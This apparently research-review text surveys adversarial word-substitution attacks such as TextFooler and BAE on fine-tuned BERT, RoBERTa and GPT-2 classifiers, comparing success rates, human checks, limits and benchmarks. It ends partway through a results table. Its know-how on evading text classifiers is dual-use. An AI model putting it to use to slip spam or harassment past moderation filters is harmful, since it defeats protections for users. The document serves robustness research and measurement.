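The original evaluations of PWWS, HotFlip and TextBugger used older networks that were not built on a pre-trained language model. TextFooler, BERT-Attack, BAE and A2T were first tested on targets that included fine-tuned BERT classifiers, so their published results apply more directly to fine-tuning.

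## How often do the attacks succeed, and how far can the figures be trusted?

Published success rates for attacks on fine-tuned classifiers range from nearly zero to nearly 100%, sometimes for variants of the same attack on the same kind of text. Much of this variation comes from the rules researchers set for the attack. The highest figures also count as successes texts in which the attack's edits changed the correct label.

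### The 2019 results

Jin and colleagues' experiment, published with TextFooler, is the usual starting point. They attacked a fine-tuned BERT and two older networks: a convolutional network, which processes text in windows of three to five words, and a recurrent network (an LSTM), which processes it word by word. The older networks used word vectors learned from general text but no pre-trained language model. Each cell gives the percentage accuracy on 1,000 test texts before and after the attack.

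| Dataset | Convolutional | Recurrent | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews (MR) | 78.0 → 2.8 | 80.7 → 3.1 | 86.0 → 11.5 |
| Long film reviews (IMDB) | 89.2 → 0.0 | 89.8 → 0.3 | 90.9 → 13.6 |
| Yelp reviews | 93.8 → 1.1 | 96.0 → 2.1 | 97.0 → 6.6 |
| News topics (AG News) | 91.5 → 1.5 | 91.3 → 3.8 | 94.2 → 12.5 |
| Fake news | 96.7 → 15.9 | 94.0 → 16.4 | 97.8 → 19.3 |

TextFooler turned between 80% and 93% of BERT's correct answers into wrong ones. The edits weren't always small. TextFooler changed 6% of the words in a long film review, but 22% in a news item, which is nine or ten words out of 43.

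Jin and colleagues found it easy to make the classifier label a real article as fake, but much harder to make it label a fake article as real. The fake-news average covers both cases, so it overstates the risk of someone getting a false story past a filter.

### Different attacks, different figures

As a baseline for their work on prompt-based fine-tuning, Raman and colleagues ran four attacks on RoBERTa-base with a standard classification head. SST-2 contains sentences from film reviews, and BoolQ contains yes/no questions about a passage. The figures are accuracies in percent, averaged over three training runs.

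| Attack | SST-2 | AG News | BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.6 | 94.5 | 80.6 |
| TextFooler | 40.2 | 42.9 | 28.2 |
| Misspellings | 45.2 | 76.8 | 42.9 |
| TextBugger | 65.4 | 61.8 | 38.3 |
| BERT-Attack | 70.3 | 79.1 | 48.1 |

On SST-2 the success rate is 57% for TextFooler and 25% for BERT-Attack. A paper that used only BERT-Attack would make this classifier look fairly robust. The ranking of the attacks also depends on the task. Misspellings are nearly as damaging as TextFooler on film reviews, but much weaker on news topics.

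BERT-Attack was the weakest of the four on all three datasets, although it had been stronger than TextFooler in its original paper's tests. A likely reason is that Raman and colleagues let the attacker change at most 10% of the words, or two in a 20-word sentence, except on AG News, where the limit was 30%. Without such a cap, TextFooler changed an average of 17% of the words in short film reviews. Raman and colleagues also ran TextBugger without its misspellings, which made it weaker than the version in its original paper.

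More recent experiments apply the same measures to other models and languages. The GPT-2 bias detectors that Turbal and colleagues attacked in 2025 lost 45% to 49% of their correct answers. Alajmi, Salman and Ahmad fine-tuned five pre-trained models to classify the sentiment of Arabic tweets (*Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness in Arabic Language Models*, July 2026). Three specialise in Arabic, while mBERT and XLM-T are multilingual. The table gives their accuracies, rounded to the nearest percent.

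| Attack | AraBERT | MARBERT | CAMeLBERT | mBERT | XLM-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94 | 99 | 95 | 87 | 94 |
| Added vowel marks | 2 | 94 | 15 | 45 | 65 |
| Look-alike letters | 0 | 86 | 17 | 48 | 73 |
| Dialect spellings | 91 | 97 | 64 | 65 | 80 |
| Words predicted by AraBERT | 81 | 60 | 71 | 48 | 50 |
| Replaced conjunctions | 36 | 98 | 74 | 83 | 55 |
| Paraphrase | 14 | 14 | 22 | 28 | 11 |

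MARBERT has the highest accuracy under four of the six attacks, but paraphrasing lowers its accuracy from 99% to 14%. AraBERT is the weakest model against three attacks and the strongest against the attack that uses replacement words supplied by AraBERT itself. This fits Garg and Ramakrishnan's suggestion that a classifier is harder to fool with words supplied by the pre-trained model it was fine-tuned from, though a single case is weak evidence.

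Some of these losses may be less serious than they look. The raw training tweets contained no vowel marks, so an operator could probably undo the first attack by removing the marks before classification. The paraphrases came from a summarisation model and differ from the originals in most of their characters. Alajmi and colleagues report automatic similarity scores but no human check, so it is unclear how many of the paraphrased tweets still express the original sentiment.

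### Would people still give the same label?

Jin and colleagues had two human judges label 100 short film reviews before and after TextFooler's edits, and the labels agreed in 92% of cases. However, these edits targeted the recurrent network. BERT is harder to fool, and TextFooler changed slightly more words per review to fool it.

Morris and colleagues asked judges to rate whether edited texts that had fooled a fine-tuned BERT preserved the original meaning, on a scale from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). Texts edited by TextFooler averaged 3.28, below the minimum of 4 that Morris and colleagues propose. In one review, "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" became "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". BERT classified the new version as negative, as many readers would.

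A grammar checker found more errors after the attack than before it in half of TextFooler's texts. Some were errors that people rarely make, such as "can't compares". Judges asked whether a short review was real or altered were right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

*How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023), a larger survey, shows how much validity varies between attacks. In it, 378 people read a mix of original reviews and reviews that nine word-based attacks had altered to fool a fine-tuned DistilBERT. They correctly labelled 88.8% of the originals and 71.9% of the altered texts. Because people mislabelled 11% of the originals, the often-quoted finding that 28% of adversarial texts change class includes a good deal of ordinary disagreement.

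The rates for single attacks allow a rough correction. Suppose each altered text either keeps its label fully or reverses it, and let s be the share that keep it. People should then be right on a share

0.888 × s + 0.112 × (1 − s)

of the altered texts. Solving this for s gives the last column:

| Attack | Correctly labelled by people | Estimated share with the old label |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 96% |
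| PWWS | 74.8% | 82% |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 77% |
| BAE | 55.4% | 57% |

The assumption is crude because some edits leave a text ambiguous. Still, it suggests that nearly all of TextFooler's successes on sentiment are real classifier errors, while many of BAE's, which can swap "good" for "bad", are not. Participants also suspected that 60% of all the altered texts had been changed by a computer, which matters if a human moderator checks what gets past the filter.

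TextFooler's success rate is much lower when its attacks must also preserve meaning, as judged by people. In *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks*, Herel, Cisneros and Mikolov (2022) attacked fine-tuned RoBERTa classifiers and had five annotators rate up to 100 text pairs per setting for similarity of meaning. They counted only the successful attacks whose average rating reached the middle of the scale.

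| Dataset | Success rate | Success rate with meaning preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews | 96.4% | 41.5% |
| Offensive tweets | 75.4% | 20.4% |
| Hate speech tweets | 69.1% | 27.0% |
| Yelp reviews | 90.5% | 7.2% |

Only about 8% of the successful Yelp attacks kept the meaning. This is compatible with the survey, because a long complaint with 15 odd substitutions may no longer make the same points but is still obviously a complaint. Only the label matters when measuring a sentiment classifier's errors. A scammer or harasser also needs the message to keep its meaning, so the lower figures are more realistic for them.

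Edits are more likely to change the correct label on tasks where details matter. Raman and colleagues gave machine learning students 250 BoolQ inputs, a third of them unaltered. The students' accuracy fell from 85% on the originals to 74% on TextFooler's versions, and their average confidence fell from 90% to 75%. These edits had fooled a classifier more robust than the standard one, so they may be harsher than usual.

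### Similarity limits and query budgets

Morris and colleagues kept TextFooler's search but tightened its loose limits, which may have inflated the success rate. They used human ratings to help choose new minimum similarities of 0.9 for word vectors and 0.98 for sentence vectors, and added the grammar checker. The table gives success rates in percent against a fine-tuned BERT for the original TextFooler, then with all the new limits, and then with one of them removed.

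| Limits | MR | IMDB | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original TextFooler | 86.6 | 85.0 | 93.2 |
| All stricter limits | 10.6 | 13.9 | 5.3 |
| No word-similarity limit | 52.9 | 87.1 | 74.6 |
| No sentence-similarity limit | 28.7 | 45.0 | 22.9 |
| No grammar checker | 11.6 | 15.0 | 5.8 |

Most of the drop comes from the word-similarity limit. On average, judges now agreed that the edits preserved the meaning, with ratings between 3.94 and 4.18. Morris and colleagues conclude that fine-tuned models are relatively robust to synonym attacks that preserve meaning and grammar.

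That conclusion is too optimistic, because strict limits also exclude good adversarial examples. Herel and colleagues tested the sentence encoder that TextFooler uses. It gives "This movie is so good" a similarity of 0.90 to the same sentence with "bad" in place of "good", and 0.89 with "tasty". Any threshold low enough to accept the harmless change to "tasty" therefore also accepts the harmful change to "bad", and a threshold of 0.98 rejects both.

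Herel and colleagues used classifiers trained on labelled data to build another encoder, which is better at telling opposites apart. With this encoder and otherwise ordinary settings, TextFooler fooled RoBERTa on 89.0% of short film reviews. Counting only the examples where annotators judged the meaning to be preserved, the rate was 61.4%. The strict version of the attack reached only 12.6% with the same encoder and 0.3% with the original one. The 61.4% is estimated from 100 rated pairs using a fairly lenient cut-off, but it suggests that the strict attack misses most valid adversarial examples.

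The query budget changes the result too, but how much depends on the search method and the limits. Morris and colleagues compared TextFooler's greedy search with a genetic algorithm on short film reviews:

| Limits | Search | Queries per text | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Greedy | 77 | 91.1% |
| Original | Genetic | 3,226 | 95.0% |
| Strict | Greedy | 27 | 10.6% |
| Strict | Genetic | 4,432 | 12.0% |

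Here, a budget over 40 times larger raised the success rate by a few percentage points, while the choice of limits changed it by about 80 points. Budgets matter more for long texts, which have more combinations of edits to search.

A fixed cap on queries can also distort comparisons between datasets. Suppose an evaluation stops every attack after 1,000 queries. TextFooler would rarely reach the cap on short film reviews. On fake-news articles, it would use about 885 queries to rank the words of an average-length text, leaving about 115 for substitutions. The classifier for long articles would look more robust only because the attack ran out of queries.

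### Fixed test sets and attackers who adapt

Running a new search against every classifier is expensive, and so is checking the results by hand. A benchmark can avoid both costs by collecting adversarial texts once and reusing them. The best-known example is AdvGLUE, from Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial GLUE*. It covers five tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of language-understanding tests. For word-level attacks, they built it as follows:

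1. They attacked three surrogate classifiers, meaning models that stand in for the ones the benchmark will later test: a fine-tuned BERT, a fine-tuned RoBERTa and an ensemble of RoBERTas.
2. They kept only texts that fooled all three, and discarded those with more than 15% of the words changed.
3. Five crowd workers labelled each remaining text. It stayed in if at least four of them agreed and their label matched the original one.

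Attacks that restructure whole sentences went through a similar process. The final test set has 4,978 examples, including some that people wrote and some with irrelevant additions such as random web links.

Few automatic attacks passed screening, which cut TextFooler's success rate on SST-2 from 95.4% to 9.0%. The breakdown Wang and colleagues give doesn't support the claim in their abstract that around 90% of the adversarial examples change the meaning or mislead human annotators. Step 2 removed 60% to 80% of the examples before any person saw them. Of the rest, 30% to 40% failed because the workers disagreed, and another 20% to 30% because the label had changed. People therefore rejected roughly half of the examples they saw, or somewhat more.

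Even so, AdvGLUE is hard for fine-tuned models. The large version of ELECTRA averaged 93.2 on the ordinary tasks and 41.7 on AdvGLUE, and RoBERTa's fell from 91.4 to 50.2. But these scores understate what an attacker could do to a particular classifier. The attacker can try the fixed texts first and, wherever those don't fool the classifier, search for new ones that do, which can only lower its accuracy further.

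In a transfer test by Jin and colleagues, BERT correctly classified 87.9% of IMDB reviews that TextFooler had altered to fool the recurrent network, compared with 90.9% of unaltered reviews. BERT would look robust if judged on these texts alone, but its accuracy fell to 13.6% when TextFooler searched against it directly.

Even retraining the same kind of model makes old adversarial texts less effective. AdvGLUE's TextFooler examples had fooled every surrogate model, including a RoBERTa. Wang and colleagues then fine-tuned a large RoBERTa with a different random seed, and it got 57% of them right on average across the tasks. A fixed set of adversarial texts measures how far a new model shares the surrogates' errors, but the new model may have others that nobody has searched for.

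*Evasion Attacks* reports that spam edits written in advance were unsuccessful, while an attack on an image classifier cut its accuracy from 98.6% to 0.4%. The paper concludes that vulnerability depends strongly on whether the input is text or images. But the image attack used the classifier's gradients and the spam edits used no feedback, which alone could explain the different results.

A fixed test set is still useful for finding failures, especially when people have checked its labels. Failures on it show real weaknesses, but an adaptive attack may still succeed against a classifier that passes.

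### What a report has to state

The following results all concern TextFooler, or its stricter variant, on short film reviews:

| Source | Fine-tuned target | Limits | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herel and colleagues | RoBERTa | Ordinary | 96.4% |
| Wang and colleagues | Average of BERT, RoBERTa and an ensemble | Ordinary | 95.4% |
| Morris and colleagues | BERT | Ordinary, own software | 91.1% |
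| Jin and colleagues | BERT | Ordinary | 86.6% |
| Raman and colleagues | RoBERTa-base | At most 10% of words changed | 57% |
| Morris and colleagues | BERT | Strict | 10.6% |

Even "ordinary" doesn't have a single meaning. Jin and colleagues give TextFooler's minimum word similarity as 0.7, while Morris and colleagues give it as 0.5. For readers to compare a robustness figure with another one, its authors need to state:

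- **The target.** This means the exact pre-trained model, the fine-tuning data, the type of classification head and the number of training runs.
- **The accuracy and the sample.** Clean accuracy has to accompany the success rate or the accuracy under attack. With 1,000 test texts, an accuracy of 40% has a sampling margin of about 3 percentage points either way, and with 100 texts about 10.
- **The attack's settings.** The name of the attack isn't enough without the software version, the similarity thresholds and the encoder behind them, any cap on changed words, and the query budget.
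- **The attacker's access.** Readers need to know whether the search ran against this very classifier, and whether it used weights, probabilities or only labels.
- **The human check.** Authors should say whether they asked about the label or the meaning, how many people answered, which model the texts had fooled, and how the same people labelled the unaltered originals.

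## How much robustness does pre-training give?

Pre-training makes a fine-tuned classifier harder to fool, but many attacks still succeed. In the clearest experiment, on news topic classification, RoBERTa kept 45% of its correct answers under the TextFooler attack, compared with 15% for the same network without pre-training. The gain varies widely between tasks and attacks, and it almost disappears under one attack.

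### Four substitutes for the pre-trained model

Since a pre-trained model outputs no task labels, researchers have used four substitutes for it, and each answers a different question.

| Substitute | What the comparison isolates | What else differs |
|---|---|---|
| The same architecture, trained on the task from random weights | What the pre-trained weights add | Clean accuracy, which is usually lower |
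| The pre-trained model with frozen weights and a simple classifier on top | What changing the weights does | Clean accuracy, and the choice of layer that feeds the simple classifier |
| A prompted classifier | How the model does the task without any training on it | Clean accuracy, the wording of the prompt, sometimes the size of the model |
| An already published classifier, which someone then fine-tunes further | What another round of fine-tuning does | The published classifier's own task and training data |

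Of the four substitutes, only the network trained from random weights shows what pre-training contributes, because the other three start from pre-trained weights and differ in what happens to them afterwards. It can't show whether fine-tuning reduces robustness, because it doesn't involve the pre-trained model.

There are several ways to build a frozen model, which seems the most natural substitute. In *On Robustness of Finetuned Transformer-based NLP Models*, Neerudu, Oota and colleagues (2023) fitted a logistic regression to the vectors from each layer of BERT and GPT-2, before and after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning changed the later layers much more than the early ones, and the frozen and fine-tuned versions differed more in accuracy at the layers that had changed more. A frozen model's score therefore depends on which layer the researchers use. It also depends on the task's labelled examples,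 since the logistic regression learns from them.

When an experiment starts from a published classifier, as those of Qin and colleagues do, the starting model has already been fine-tuned once. Any harm from that first round is present in both models being compared.

### The same network without pre-training

Raman and colleagues trained RoBERTa-base from random weights on the labelled data in the usual way, then attacked both it and the pre-trained version. The table gives accuracy in percent before and after each attack. The share kept is accuracy after the attack divided by accuracy before it, or one minus the attack success rate.

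| Task and attack | Without pre-training | Share kept | With pre-training | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ, TextFooler | 67.0 → 14.8 | 22% | 80.6 → 28.2 | 35% |
| BoolQ, TextBugger | 67.0 → 17.5 | 26% | 80.6 → 38.3 | 48% |
| AG News, TextFooler | 89.5 → 13.4 | 15% | 94.5 → 42.9 | 45% |
| AG News, TextBugger | 89.5 → 19.4 | 22% | 94.5 → 61.8 | 65% |

On AG News, pre-training tripled the share of correct answers that stayed correct under either attack. On BoolQ, the gain was smaller and less certain. The network without pre-training scored 67.0%, which is poor for yes/no questions and means it had barely learned the task. Its accuracy under TextFooler also varied by about 4 points between training runs.

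The two classifiers got different texts right, which can distort a comparison of the shares of correct answers that survived the attack. This difference can't explain the result on AG News. Of the 1,000 test texts, both classifiers must have been right on at least 840. In the worst case for pre-training, they shared exactly 840, and every text that only the pre-trained model got right survived the attack. Even then, the pre-trained model kept 324 of the 840 shared texts (39%), while the other network kept at most 134 (16%). On BoolQ the same calculation can't rule this explanation out, because the pre-trained model was right on so many more texts that all its surviving answers could be on texts the other network got wrong.

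The training recipe raises a more serious doubt. Raman and colleagues used the same low learning rate for all their models and at most 20 passes over the data, which suits weights that need only small adjustments. In *Downstream Datasets Make Surprisingly Good Pretraining Corpora*, Krishna, Garg and colleagues (2022) also trained RoBERTa-base on AG News from random weights and reached 91.9%, compared with 89.5% for Raman and colleagues. A better-trained control might therefore be somewhat more robust, though I would be surprised if it closed the 30-point gap.

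In *On the Robustness of Self-Attentive Models*, Hsieh, Cheng and colleagues (2019) compared a fine-tuned BERT with a smaller BERT without pre-training and with an LSTM. They attacked the models on the same 100 Yelp reviews, which every model in the paper had classified correctly. Each attack looks for a single word whose replacement changes the predicted label. The table gives the attacks' success rates in percent.

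| How the attack picks the word and its replacement | LSTM | BERT without pre-training | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random word, random replacement | 1.1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Each word in turn, synonyms from a list | 27 | 15 | 6 |
| Word with the highest or lowest attention score, any replacement | 62 | 35 | 17 |
| Word whose removal changes the output most, any replacement | 79 | 53 | 52 |

An attention score is the weight the network gives to a word when it combines information from the whole text. Pre-training cut the success rate by about half under the attention attack and by more than half under the synonym attack, although with only 100 reviews the synonym attack's drop from 15% to 6% is barely larger than chance would produce. Pre-training made no real difference against the strongest attack, which may use any word in the vocabulary and so can turn "a good restaurant" into "a bad restaurant".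 When people labelled the texts that had fooled BERT this way, they gave the original label only 65% of the time. In many of these cases BERT was probably responding correctly to a changed meaning, which pre-training shouldn't prevent.

BERT held up better than older networks when Jin and colleagues attacked them with TextFooler. In Hsieh and colleagues' tests, even a BERT without pre-training was harder to fool than the LSTM, despite lower clean accuracy (87.3% against 90.7%), so some of BERT's lead comes from its architecture. The tests can't separate the effects of architecture and pre-training exactly, because the BERT without pre-training had only three layers, while the standard small BERT has twelve.

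This kind of control works only on tasks that a network can learn from labelled examples alone. Hsieh and colleagues dropped the control from their test on textual entailment, where the classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another, because the control's accuracy was too low. Krishna and colleagues' RoBERTa without pre-training scored 31.8% on the same three-class task, slightly worse than guessing. On such tasks a classifier needs pre-training to work at all, so there is no sensible figure for how much robustness pre-training adds.

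### Unfamiliar data and wrong labels

Two papers with nearly opposite titles often come up in this debate. Neither contains an adversarial attack, and they don't test the same thing.

Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, tested classifiers on texts of a different kind from those in their training data. They left out adversarial examples, arguing that these often have little to do with real-world performance. In one test, they trained classifiers on short film reviews by critics (SST-2) and tested them on long reviews by ordinary viewers (IMDB), then did the reverse. Each table cell gives the percentage accuracy first on the kind of review used in training, then on the other kind.

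| Classifier | Trained on short reviews | Trained on long reviews |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM with word2vec | 87.5 → 78.0 | 89.9 → 63.7 |
| Convolutional network with word2vec | 85.3 → 81.0 | 91.0 → 83.0 |
| BERT-base | 91.9 → 87.5 | 91.8 → 87.6 |
| RoBERTa-large | 95.6 → 92.8 | 94.3 → 91.0 |

The pre-trained transformers have the highest accuracy throughout, but they don't always lose less than other models when the data changes. BERT-base lost 4.4 points going from short to long reviews, the same as the convolutional network. The transformers' advantage is clearer going from long to short reviews, and largest on a task that involves rating how similar two sentences are. When Hendrycks and colleagues switched from image captions to video captions on that task, the LSTM's correlation with human ratings fell from 75.7 to 38.3, while RoBERTa's stayed at about 94. Most classifiers lost little on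 restaurant reviews split by cuisine.

Hendrycks and colleagues also tested whether a film-review classifier becomes less confident when given a text that isn't a film review. They set a confidence threshold that flagged 95% of these other texts, then measured the share of real reviews it also flagged. This false-alarm rate was 92% for the LSTM with word2vec and 33% for BERT-base. RoBERTa did worse than BERT, at 43%, although it was pre-trained on far more text.

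These comparisons don't isolate the effect of pre-training, because the older networks used word2vec or GloVe word vectors, which were also trained on general text. GloVe was trained on about 840 billion tokens, compared with roughly 3 billion for BERT. The comparisons are between older networks with pre-trained word vectors and transformers that are pre-trained throughout.

In *Pretrained Transformers Do not Always Improve Robustness*, Mishra, Sachdeva and Baral (2022) corrupted the training data and left the test texts unchanged. They flipped the labels of randomly chosen film reviews, trained ten classifiers of the same types as in Hendrycks and colleagues' work, and measured accuracy on correctly labelled reviews. In their summary, they report that when 30% of the training labels were wrong, accuracy fell from 94.3% to 80.4% for transformers, but only from 86.3% to 82.9% for LSTMs.

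The results for individual models are less dramatic:

| Classifier | Correct labels | 30% of labels flipped |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 91.4 | 80.4 |
| BERT-large | 93.7 | 88.0 |
| RoBERTa-large | 94.9 | 88.7 |
| LSTM with word2vec | 86.3 | 82.9 |
| LSTM with GloVe | 85.9 | 81.7 |
| Convolutional network with word2vec | 89.5 | 72.8 |
| Sum of word2vec vectors | 80.8 | 80.5 |

The 80.4% in the summary is the score of BERT-base, the weakest of the three transformers. The transformers' average accuracy fell 7.6 points, from 93.3% to 85.7%, compared with 3.8 points for the two LSTMs. Even so, the two large transformers remained the most accurate of all ten classifiers.

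Mishra and colleagues rank the classifiers by a score that, for the first steps, divides the increase in flipped labels by the accuracy lost. This favors classifiers with little accuracy to lose. The top scorer, which adds up word vectors, had the lowest accuracy of the ten on clean data.

Both titles can therefore be right, because pre-trained transformers perform better on many kinds of unfamiliar text but lose more accuracy than LSTMs when many training labels are wrong. The experiments of Raman and colleagues and Hsieh and colleagues are more relevant to edited inputs than either paper.

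### Does the pre-training task matter?

There are reasons to expect the pre-training objective to affect robustness. A model trained to fill in masked words learns to work with incomplete input. ELECTRA's training seems even more relevant to word-substitution attacks, because the model learns to detect plausible replacements in a text. Clark and colleagues point out that it also learns from every token instead of only the masked ones. Next-word prediction doesn't train a model to handle missing words or detect replaced ones.

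Raman and colleagues fine-tuned and attacked models of both main types on AG News, again with a standard classification head:

| Model | Pre-training task | Clean accuracy | TextFooler | TextBugger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-base | Masked words | 94.5 | 42.9 | 61.8 |
| BERT-base | Masked words | 93.7 | 37.5 | 58.9 |
| GPT-2 | Next word | 93.7 | 27.6 | 58.2 |
| RoBERTa-base without pre-training | None | 89.5 | 13.4 | 19.4 |

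BERT and GPT-2 have the same clean accuracy, so they are easy to compare. BERT was ten points ahead of GPT-2 under TextFooler, but under TextBugger the difference was within the variation between training runs. TextFooler could choose from 50 synonyms per word and TextBugger from only five, so GPT-2 may be weaker only when the attacker has more options. Both kinds of pre-training gave much more robustness than no pre-training.

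On BoolQ, GPT-2 reached a clean accuracy of 61.0%, lower than the RoBERTa model without pre-training. It scored 20.2% under TextFooler, close to BERT's 21.8%, but this is weak evidence about the effect of the pre-training task because GPT-2 hadn't learned to answer the questions.

The order reverses when the edits are random. Neerudu and colleagues deleted, swapped and added words or changed characters without regard to the classifier's output, and GPT-2 kept a larger share of its score than BERT or T5, a Google model that reads a text and writes its answer as text. However, GPT-2 had a lower clean score than BERT on all nine tasks, and a score that starts close to chance can't fall much. On sentiment, where both were accurate, changing a tenth of the characters left GPT-2 with 86% of its score and BERT with 84%. That difference is too small to outweigh the ten-point gap under TextFooler,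 and the two results aren't directly comparable because TextFooler chooses its edits to fool the classifier.

The evidence on ELECTRA is just as hard to read. Its average on AdvGLUE was well below RoBERTa's, even though the test consists largely of texts selected for fooling BERT and RoBERTa, which should have given ELECTRA an advantage. But the breakdown that Wang and colleagues give shows that the gap comes from two of the five tasks:

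| AdvGLUE task | ELECTRA-large | RoBERTa-large |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (SST-2) | 58.6 | 58.5 |
| Duplicate questions (QQP) | 61.4 | 57.1 |
| Does the sentence answer the question? (QNLI) | 57.5 | 52.5 |
| Entailment, two classes (RTE) | 23.0 | 45.4 |
| Entailment, three classes (MNLI) | 14.6 | 50.8 |

ELECTRA did as well as RoBERTa or better on the first three tasks. It scored far below chance on the entailment tasks. This suggests a problem specific to entailment, or to those fine-tuning runs, more than a general weakness of its pre-training. Qin and colleagues' two ELECTRA pairs gained robustness from further fine-tuning, unlike their eight BERT pairs, but the ELECTRA and BERT models differed in other ways besides the pre-training task.

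A fair test would hold the architecture, data and amount of training constant and vary only the pre-training task. *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?* (2025) comes close, with 38 models of 210 million to 1 billion parameters and more than 15,000 fine-tuning and evaluation runs. It concludes that masked-word training is still necessary for good results across all tasks, and that the best way to get a strong classifier is to take an existing next-word model and continue training it on masked words. These conclusions are about performance on ordinary test data. Running TextFooler on the same 38 models would show how the pre-training task affects robustness much better than any comparison of BERT with GPT-2.

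Krishna and colleagues separated the effect of the pre-training task from that of the pre-training data by pre-training models only on the unlabelled texts of the dataset used for fine-tuning. For AG News, this was 27 megabytes of text, compared with many gigabytes in a standard corpus. RoBERTa-base reached 94.3% accuracy on AG News after this pre-training, 94.2% after pre-training on Wikipedia and books, and 91.9% with no pre-training. ELECTRA-small did better with the dataset's own texts than with the standard corpus on seven of ten datasets.

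Clean accuracy is a poor guide to whether a developer could get most of the robustness without a large corpus, because models with similar accuracy can make quite different mistakes. On three-class entailment, one ELECTRA model was pre-trained on the task's own text and another on the large corpus, and exactly one of the two was right on 14.8% of the texts. For two models with the same pre-training, the figure was 6% to 7%. Krishna and colleagues ran no adversarial attacks, so their experiment doesn't show whether the gain on AG News comes from the large corpus or from the practice of predicting words.

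## Is a fine-tuned classifier easier to fool than the model it was tuned from?

A fine-tuned classifier is usually easier to fool than the model it was tuned from, but most of the evidence is about fine-tuning a classifier for a second time. In eight of ten pairs of published classifiers, attacks succeeded more often on the later model than on the one it came from. In a controlled experiment, an extra round of fine-tuning raised the success rate in 88 of 120 comparisons. Neither result shows what the first round does to a pre-trained model. Some experiments come closer to testing this. Researchers attacked both a frozen model and its fine-tuned version, and the frozen version was harder to fool. However, the clearest of these experiments used a model that its developers had trained to resist attacks.

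### Ten pairs from a public model library

Developers often fine-tune a classifier that someone else has already fine-tuned. The original is called the upstream model and the new one the downstream model. Qin and colleagues collected 45,688 text classifiers from Hugging Face in January 2024 and identified which were fine-tuned from which. Where developers hadn't filled in the field for the upstream model, the researchers used ChatGPT to extract its name from the model's description. The extracted name was correct for 97 of the 100 models they checked by hand. They then chose ten upstream-downstream pairs, mostly by requiring documented training data and at least 30 recent downloads for both models.

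Qin and colleagues attacked each model with six programs: TextFooler, PWWS, TextBugger, HotFlip, SCPN (which paraphrases whole sentences) and one that uses a generative network to produce new texts close to the original. They used 100 texts from each of four English review datasets (SST-2, IMDB, Rotten Tomatoes and Amazon). For every pair of models, they subtracted the attack success rate on the upstream model from the rate on the downstream one, then averaged the difference over all 24 combinations of attack and dataset. The tasks in the table are inferred from the models' names.

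| Upstream task | Downstream task | Type | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech in tweets | Harassment in Spanish tweets | BERT | Up by over 30 points |
| Review sentiment | Review sentiment | BERT | Up |
| Financial sentiment (FinBERT) | Central bank statements | BERT | Up |
| Financial sentiment (FinBERT) | Cryptocurrency | BERT | Up |
| Financial sentiment (FinBERT) | Environmental, social and governance topics | BERT | Up by over 35 points |
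| Chinese sentiment | Chinese sentiment | BERT | Up |
| Sentiment of financial news | Finance | BERT | Up |
| Japanese sentiment | Japanese sentiment | BERT | Up |
| Signs of suicide risk | Signs of suicide risk | ELECTRA | Down |
| Malay and English text | Malay and English text | ELECTRA | Down |

The paper gives two figures for the average rise, 16.84 and 12.60 points. The first is the average over the eight BERT-type pairs, which include RoBERTa models. The second appears to be the average over all ten pairs, although the introduction presents it as the figure for BERT. If both are correct, the eight pairs rose by a total of 134.7 points and all ten by 126.0, so the two ELECTRA pairs fell by about 4.4 points on average.

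Chance alone probably doesn't explain eight rises out of eight. If fine-tuning were equally likely to raise or lower the success rate, eight independent pairs would all rise only once in 256 tries. But three of the pairs start from the same FinBERT model, so they aren't fully independent. If that model is unusually hard to fool on film reviews, all three classifiers tuned from it will look worse by comparison. With the two ELECTRA pairs included, eight or more rises out of ten would happen by chance about 5% of the time.

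More seriously, the attack texts rarely suit the classifiers. Only one of the ten pairs was built for English reviews. Qin and colleagues count an attack as successful if the model gives an incorrect prediction, but a classifier for environmental and governance topics has no correct answer for a film review. Its predictions on such texts are close to arbitrary, and small edits may easily change them.

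This could explain the two largest rises. In one, the developers had tuned an English hate-speech detector on Spanish tweets, but the attacks used English text. In the other, they had retrained FinBERT to classify topics that film reviews hardly ever mention, instead of sentiment, which film reviews do express. The average rise over the other six BERT-type pairs is below 12 points. A fair test would attack each classifier on texts from its own task, though that is difficult when the two models do different tasks.

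The ELECTRA result is weaker still. Qin and colleagues noticed the difference between the two types after they had the results. With only two pairs, both would fall by chance one time in four. They attribute the result to ELECTRA's pre-training to detect replaced words, but the upstream models had the same pre-training, so it doesn't explain why further fine-tuning would make them more robust.

The paper advises security-conscious developers to use BERT-type classifiers as they are and to fine-tune ELECTRA ones. The advice about BERT only helps if a published classifier already does the task the developer needs. For example, a developer who needs to detect harassment in Spanish can't use an English hate-speech detector instead, however robust it is.

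### One round of fine-tuning or two

Turbal and colleagues avoided the mismatch between texts and tasks by training the classifiers themselves. They used three two-class datasets, for detecting gender bias, political bias and hate speech. In the direct condition, they fine-tuned a pre-trained model on 600 examples of the target task. In the other condition, they first trained it on 12,000 examples of one of the other two tasks and then on the same 600. Both classifiers did the same task, and the researchers attacked both with TextFooler and A2T.

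The experiment therefore compares a classifier fine-tuned once with one fine-tuned twice. The directly trained classifier is used in place of the pre-trained model, so any harm from the first stage of fine-tuning affects both classifiers, as it does in the Hugging Face pairs.

Each cell in the table gives two attack success rates in percent, the first with direct fine-tuning and the second with the earlier stage added. Both are averages over the two attacks, and the second is also averaged over the two possible earlier tasks. The last column counts the comparisons, out of 12 for each model, in which the success rate rose.

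| Model | Gender bias | Political bias | Hate speech | Rises out of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 39.7 → 47.8 | 45.7 → 51.4 | 46.3 → 47.2 | 10 |
| GPT-2-medium | 45.2 → 49.1 | 35.0 → 44.5 | 41.3 → 42.3 | 11 |
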